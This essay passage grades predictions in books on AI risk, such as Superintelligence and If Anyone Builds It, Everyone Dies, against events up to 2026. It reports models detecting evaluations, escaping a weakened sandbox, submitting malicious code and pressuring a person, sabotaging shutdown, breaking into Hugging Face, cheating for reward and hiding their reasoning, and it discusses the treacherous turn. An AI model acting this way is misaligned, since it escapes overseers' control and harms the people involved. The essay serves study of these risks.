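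A specific, non-obvious forecast about technology several decades away therefore seems to come true perhaps a third to half of the time, if the scorer is fairly generous. Forecasts about AI have probably done worse. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) judged expert predictions of when AI would arrive to be unreliable and overconfident. But a hit rate gives every forecast the same weight. Kurzweil has long put human-level AI in 2029, and if that is about right, it will matter much more than his mistaken forecast about three-dimensional telephone calls.

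### A bet that its own terms could not settle

A forecast can be hard to score even when it gives a number and a date. In *Our Final Century* (2003), the British astronomer Martin Rees predicted that by 2020 a biological attack or accident would have killed a million people. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker bet $400 against him in 2017. By then, according to Ridley's *Wuhan wager*, Rees was predicting that one case of "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties within a six-month period starting no later than the end of 2020. "Casualties" usually includes people who fall ill, so Rees could win the bet with fewer deaths than his book had predicted.

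Covid-19 easily met the number and the date, with about 1.4 million confirmed deaths in the second half of 2020 alone. But it counts as "bioerror" only if the virus escaped from a laboratory, and scientists still disagree about whether it came from a laboratory or an animal. Neither man had expected to need a rule for deciding this. In *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker*, Rees (2021) was still discussing whether it was time to name a winner.

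In 2022 Rees and Pinker borrowed a rule from Metaculus, a forecasting website, to settle their bet. Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, two of eleven listed public health agencies had stated that Covid-19 more likely than not came from a laboratory leak. As the deadline approached, none had, so Pinker won. Ridley, who thinks the virus came from a laboratory, objects that the agencies were never likely to take a position. One belonged to the Chinese government, and another, Public Health England, no longer existed.

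Pinker won a bet that he thought he had probably lost on the facts. He told Ridley that he put the chance of a lab leak at about 60%. His letter *The inside story of my Covid bio bet* (Pinker, 2024) acknowledged that his win did not settle the scientific question. Later statements haven't settled it either. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) asserts that the virus came from a laboratory, while a World Health Organization expert panel found that much of the necessary information was still missing, and the WHO's director-general said that all hypotheses must remain under consideration (WHO, 2025). The argument intensified again in July 2026 after the release of the pandemic diaries of Anthony Fauci, the American health official (Carlson, 2026, *Animal spillover?*).

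Rees was right about the size and date of the disaster, but its cause is unresolved. A bet on "human-level AI" could easily also end unresolved, with both sides agreeing about what the machines can do but not about whether that counts as human-level.

### The claims and their marks

The table shows how well the most testable claims in four books that warn about AI and two sceptical ones had held up by December 2026. Stuart Russell, who wrote *Human Compatible* (2019), is an AI researcher at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, wrote *The Coming Wave* (2023) with Michael Bhaskar. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna wrote *The AI Con* (2025).

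| Book | Claim | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligence* | Experts see a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040 | Not yet testable |
| *Superintelligence* | At its recent rate of progress, a Go program might beat the world champion in about a decade | No score: progress sped up |
| *Superintelligence* | Nobody will emulate a whole human brain within about fifteen years | Not yet testable, but on course |
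| *Superintelligence* | An AI that understands language as well as an adult will be at most a short step from doing everything else people can | Refuted |
| *Superintelligence* | AI may recognise that people are testing it | Borne out |
| *Superintelligence* | AI may hide hostile aims until it is strong enough to win | Not yet testable |
| *Human Compatible* | Language and common sense await conceptual breakthroughs | Mostly refuted |
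| *Human Compatible* | A machine pursuing a goal may resist being switched off | Borne out in tests |
| *The Coming Wave* | With a little human help, AI will turn $100,000 into $1 million by about 2024 | Refuted |
| *The Coming Wave* | AI will do this alone by about 2026 to 2028 | Not yet testable |
| *The Coming Wave* | Powerful AI will become cheap and spread widely | Borne out |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | AI trained to succeed will get round obstacles in ways nobody asked for | Borne out |
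| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Superintelligence built with anything like present methods will kill everyone | Not yet testable |
| *AI Snake Oil* | AI cannot reliably predict how individual lives will turn out | Borne out so far |
| *The AI Con* | Language models only imitate text and cannot reason | Refuted as a claim about what they can do |

The marks should not be added up, because the claims differ greatly in importance and several were easy to get right. "AI will spread widely" was a safe forecast in 2023, because cheap copies have followed most useful technologies. Chinese companies do now publish models that anyone can download, and these are only some months behind the best American ones.

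### Dates and pace

Bostrom reported expert surveys instead of giving his own date for human-level AI, which the surveys defined as a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median expert gave a 10% chance of it by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. No such machine existed at the end of 2022, so the 10% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.1², or 0.01. That is a good score, since lower is better, but anyone who thought the idea absurd and answered 0% would have scored 0.

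The three dates also imply that the experts expected progress to speed up. If the chance had stayed constant from year to year, 10% over the nine years from 2013 to 2022 would have become 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, over the twenty-seven years to 2040, but the experts said 50%.

METR, which measures what AI systems can do, tracks the length of tasks that a model completes half of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour, mostly for software tasks. In November 2026 METR reported that public models could handle tasks of up to 27 hours and that the figure was doubling about every 3.6 months. That month, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

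Most jobs are not like software tasks, though, and many require manual work. So the 2040 forecast is still unresolved, but it now looks more likely to be too late than too early. Bostrom leaned the wrong way in thinking that the surveys put too little weight on very late dates, although he also allowed that human-level AI might come "considerably sooner" than mid-century, in a passage that Brundage (2015) quotes in *Taking superintelligence seriously*. Russell's timeline in *Human Compatible* was about eighty years, which he called more conservative than a typical researcher's. That forecast runs until 2099, but it looks very slow today.

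Bostrom's forecast for the board game Go was also too slow. He noted that programs had reached the level of a very strong amateur and were gaining about one rank a year, and that at this rate they might beat the world champion in about a decade. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, in May 2017, less than three years after *Superintelligence* came out.

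Bostrom's forecast gets no score because it was conditional on a rate of progress that did not continue, but a reader who relied on it would have expected the win about seven years too late. In January 2016, most AI researchers also still expected a program to need close to a decade to beat the best Go players, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* (2016). AlphaGo combined learning from human games with practice by trial and error, and no one could have predicted how well that would work by extrapolating from older programs.

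People usually expect alarm books to err in the opposite direction, by predicting events that come late or never. The famines Ehrlich predicted never came, and most mid-twentieth-century predictions of human-level AI were far too early, as Bostrom noted in his first chapter (summarised by the *Superintelligence Reading Group*). Bostrom and Russell probably learned from that history and allowed more time.

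Suleyman was bolder, and less accurate in the short run. He proposed testing whether an AI could turn $100,000 into $1 million in a few months by selling goods online. He thought AI would manage this with minor human help within about a year, and alone within three to five years. In 2025 Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in its office, and the shop lost money. Models have improved a great deal since, so the longer forecast could still come true.

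### From human-level AI to superintelligence

Bostrom's most distinctive forecast in *Superintelligence* was about what would happen after AI reached human level. According to Goertzel (2015), Bostrom expected the step to superintelligence to take years rather than decades, while many surveyed experts expected a longer gap. Bostrom described the speed of improvement as effort divided by difficulty, so if researchers double their effort but the remaining problems become twice as hard, progress continues at the same speed. At what he called the crossover, the AI begins to supply most of the effort. Each improvement then increases the effort available for the next, and progress accelerates unless the problems get harder just as fast.

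Anthropic's figures suggest that AI is approaching the crossover but hasn't reached it. The company estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate is rough because it relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and because people supervised the work. AI seems weaker at original research. In October the research group Epoch AI let two models run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments and asked them to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. One achieved 15% of the human method's gain and the other 2%.

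The economist Robin Hanson disputed Bostrom's forecast in 2014, arguing that no single project could improve its AI vastly faster than the rest of the world, because intelligence consists of many separate skills and no single change would improve them all. So far Hanson has been right. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed close in capability, and rivals have quickly matched most advances. But Bostrom expected a decisive lead to open only after the crossover, so the evidence to date doesn't show which of them is right.

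The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio suggested in 2015 that AI research might run into a "wall" of growing complexity. No wall has appeared, and Bengio has since become one of the best-known people warning about AI's dangers. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, another computer scientist, surveyed members of an association of AI researchers and found that 92% thought superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon, according to BioEdge. He defined that as more than 25 years away, so their forecast runs to 2041.

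### How AI systems behave when people test them

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom warned of what he called the treacherous turn. An AI with bad goals might behave well while it was weak, because it understood that its developers would otherwise correct it or switch it off. Good behaviour in tests would then be poor evidence of good goals. The warning includes two claims, that AI can tell when people are testing it and that it will use this ability to hide hostile aims.

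Recent results strongly support the first claim. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an evaluation of its behaviour. When Anthropic tested the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed-off computer system), it used files or passwords from outside in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. The drop is encouraging, but the model's suspicion that it was being tested makes it harder to interpret. Anthropic may have trained the newer model better, or the model may have noticed the tests more often. Anthropic said that this suspicion made the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict.

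Evidence for the second claim is much weaker. In the worst behaviour that researchers have published, the AI mostly did not hide its intentions until the right moment. In a test by the institute in July 2026, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and set up fake accounts to pressure the person who ran it. When researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, it attacked just as often. An AI waiting for a chance to win would have behaved better in the test, but the results would not reveal an AI that was good enough at waiting.

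Russell, Yudkowsky and Soares share Bostrom's argument that staying switched on or keeping its goals unchanged would be a useful subgoal for almost any AI. As Russell puts it, a robot can't fetch the coffee if it is dead. Researchers have now seen some of this behaviour. In 2025 Palisade Research found that, to finish a task, several models sometimes interfered with an attempt to shut them down. In October 2026 Apollo Research reported that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, occasionally reasoned without prompting about how its actions during training would shape later models. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, their behaviour was also very close to what Yudkowsky and Soares had described ten months earlier.

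These results support the argument about subgoals, but sceptics can reasonably object that most come from tests designed to provoke such behaviour. A model that sabotages its own shutdown may have learned in training that finishing tasks earns rewards, and have no wider aim of surviving. That would still be a concern, because none of the books' arguments depends on a machine valuing its survival for its own sake.

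### What the older books missed

Neither Bostrom nor Russell foresaw that the most capable AI systems would begin as programs trained to predict human writing. Bostrom considered several routes to superintelligence, including AI, emulated brains, genetic selection and connections between brains and computers. He thought AI the most likely, which looks right. But he paid little attention to language, and he repeated a common view that a machine able to understand language as well as an adult would be at most a short step from doing everything else people can do. Models passed most reasonable tests of understanding ordinary text by about 2023. More than three years later they still can't do everything else, although a defender of this view could say the step is proving fairly short.

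Russell listed language and common sense among the problems that still needed conceptual breakthroughs, and argued that faster computers alone would mostly give wrong answers sooner. Google researchers had invented the transformer two years before his book came out. Developers then solved much of both problems by training transformers on more text with more computing power. They also added new methods, such as rewarding models for correct reasoning, so Russell was not entirely wrong.

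This history affects one of the best-known arguments in the older books, that an AI might do what people asked for instead of what they wished they had asked for. Brundage compares Bostrom's superintelligence to a genie that behaves this way. Stuart Armstrong, one of Bostrom's colleagues, gave the example of an AI told to keep people safe and happy that entombs everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips. Today's chatbots can recognize that nobody wants this, because they were trained on millions of pages about what people want.

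Bostrom had anticipated part of this objection. He wrote that an AI might understand what its designers meant and still pursue the goal they had actually given it. So the success of language models removes the danger of simple misunderstanding but not the danger of wrong goals. Goertzel complained in 2015 that Bostrom and Yudkowsky treated the problems of one design, a machine that maximises a reward, as problems of AI in general. This was a good objection for the first chatbots, which mostly imitated people. It has become weaker since developers began to train models heavily by rewarding success, because models trained this way sometimes cheat to get the reward.

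Training on text also had a benefit that the older books didn't predict. Many models work through a problem in words before they answer, so people can read their reasoning and sometimes catch a bad plan. This may not last. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows.

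### The sceptical books

Narayanan and Kapoor's main claim in *AI Snake Oil*, that software can't reliably predict individual lives, has held up well. Some of the best evidence predates the book. In one contest, 160 teams used thousands of facts about American families to predict how their children would be doing at fifteen, and the best entries were barely more accurate than a simple formula that used four facts. The limit seems to come more from chance events and missing information than from weak software, so better AI may not help much.

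They also doubted that a rogue AI was an urgent danger, but gave no date or number to score. AI agents' behaviour in 2026 makes that doubt harder to defend, though it caused no disaster.

*The AI Con* has done worse. Bender and Hanna describe chatbots as machines that extrude synthetic text without understanding. If this means that the systems can only recombine what people have written, the mathematical results of 2026 refute it. In December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which concerns the possible shapes of four-dimensional space and had been unresolved for decades. The main result has a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The model could not have copied that proof from its training text, because nobody had written one.

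Bender and Hanna could reply that understanding means connecting words to the world and intending to communicate, which no proof can demonstrate. On that definition their claim stands, but it no longer predicts what AI will be able to do. They had a stronger case that companies exaggerate their products and that employers would use AI to make jobs worse. They may well be right about employers in some trades, but the book's evidence is mostly individual cases, and the larger effects on employment are still unfolding.

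### Whether the extinction claim can be tested

The founders of Mechanize, a company that makes training material for AI systems, argued in a November 2025 essay that no evidence could count against the main claim of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* until it is too late. Yudkowsky and Soares can treat a model's misbehavior as support, and if a model behaves well, they can answer that it is still too weak to gain from misbehaving or that it knows people are watching.

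The book's middle section tells the story of a fictional AI called Sable, whose developers set it to work on hard mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis, and which then escapes and eventually destroys humanity. Fourteen months after publication, AI did help to prove the hypothesis, but it did not destroy humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares present the story as one way that events might go, so neither outcome counts for or against the book's accuracy. The same is true of Ehrlich's scenarios.

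Yudkowsky and Soares reply that some outcomes are easier to predict than the path to them. A beginner who plays a strong chess program can't foresee its moves but can be confident of losing. They give no date for superintelligence because they think the timing is much harder to predict than the result. They also argue that the lack of a safe test is part of the danger, because engineers usually learn from failures, but the first superintelligence to fail badly would leave nobody alive to learn from it. They compare the problem to a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but mostly can't repair after launch.

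The chess comparison is weaker than it looks. People expect a strong chess program to win because they have watched such programs win millions of games, but nobody has watched a superintelligence compete with humans. Yudkowsky and Soares must therefore rely on argument instead of experience, and even a good argument can contain a mistake that nobody noticed.

Their point about testing is sound, however, and it also undermines the popular argument that every past prediction of humanity's end has failed. Nobody would be left to record a success, so the record could only contain failures. It can still show that people who predict smaller catastrophes, such as Ehrlich's famines, tend to exaggerate, which is a fair reason for caution about predictions of larger ones.

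The claim can also be tested indirectly, by checking what it implies about weaker systems. To use invented numbers, suppose a reader gives the argument a 10% chance of being right. If it is right, today's models have a 90% chance of sometimes working against their developers' instructions. If it is wrong, the chance is still 60%, because clumsy training could cause the same behaviour. Seeing the misbehaviour should then raise the reader's estimate from 10% to about 14%. Seeing none after a thorough search would have lowered it to about 3%.

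The incidents of 2026 are only modest evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares, because many people who reject their conclusion also expected such incidents. If the incidents count for their conclusion, years of good behaviour by increasingly capable models would count against it. Yudkowsky and Soares could discount that evidence if the models detected that they were being tested, as today's models often do. A fairer test would need to establish whether a model behaves well only when it detects signs of being watched, and researchers don't yet have a reliable way to do that.
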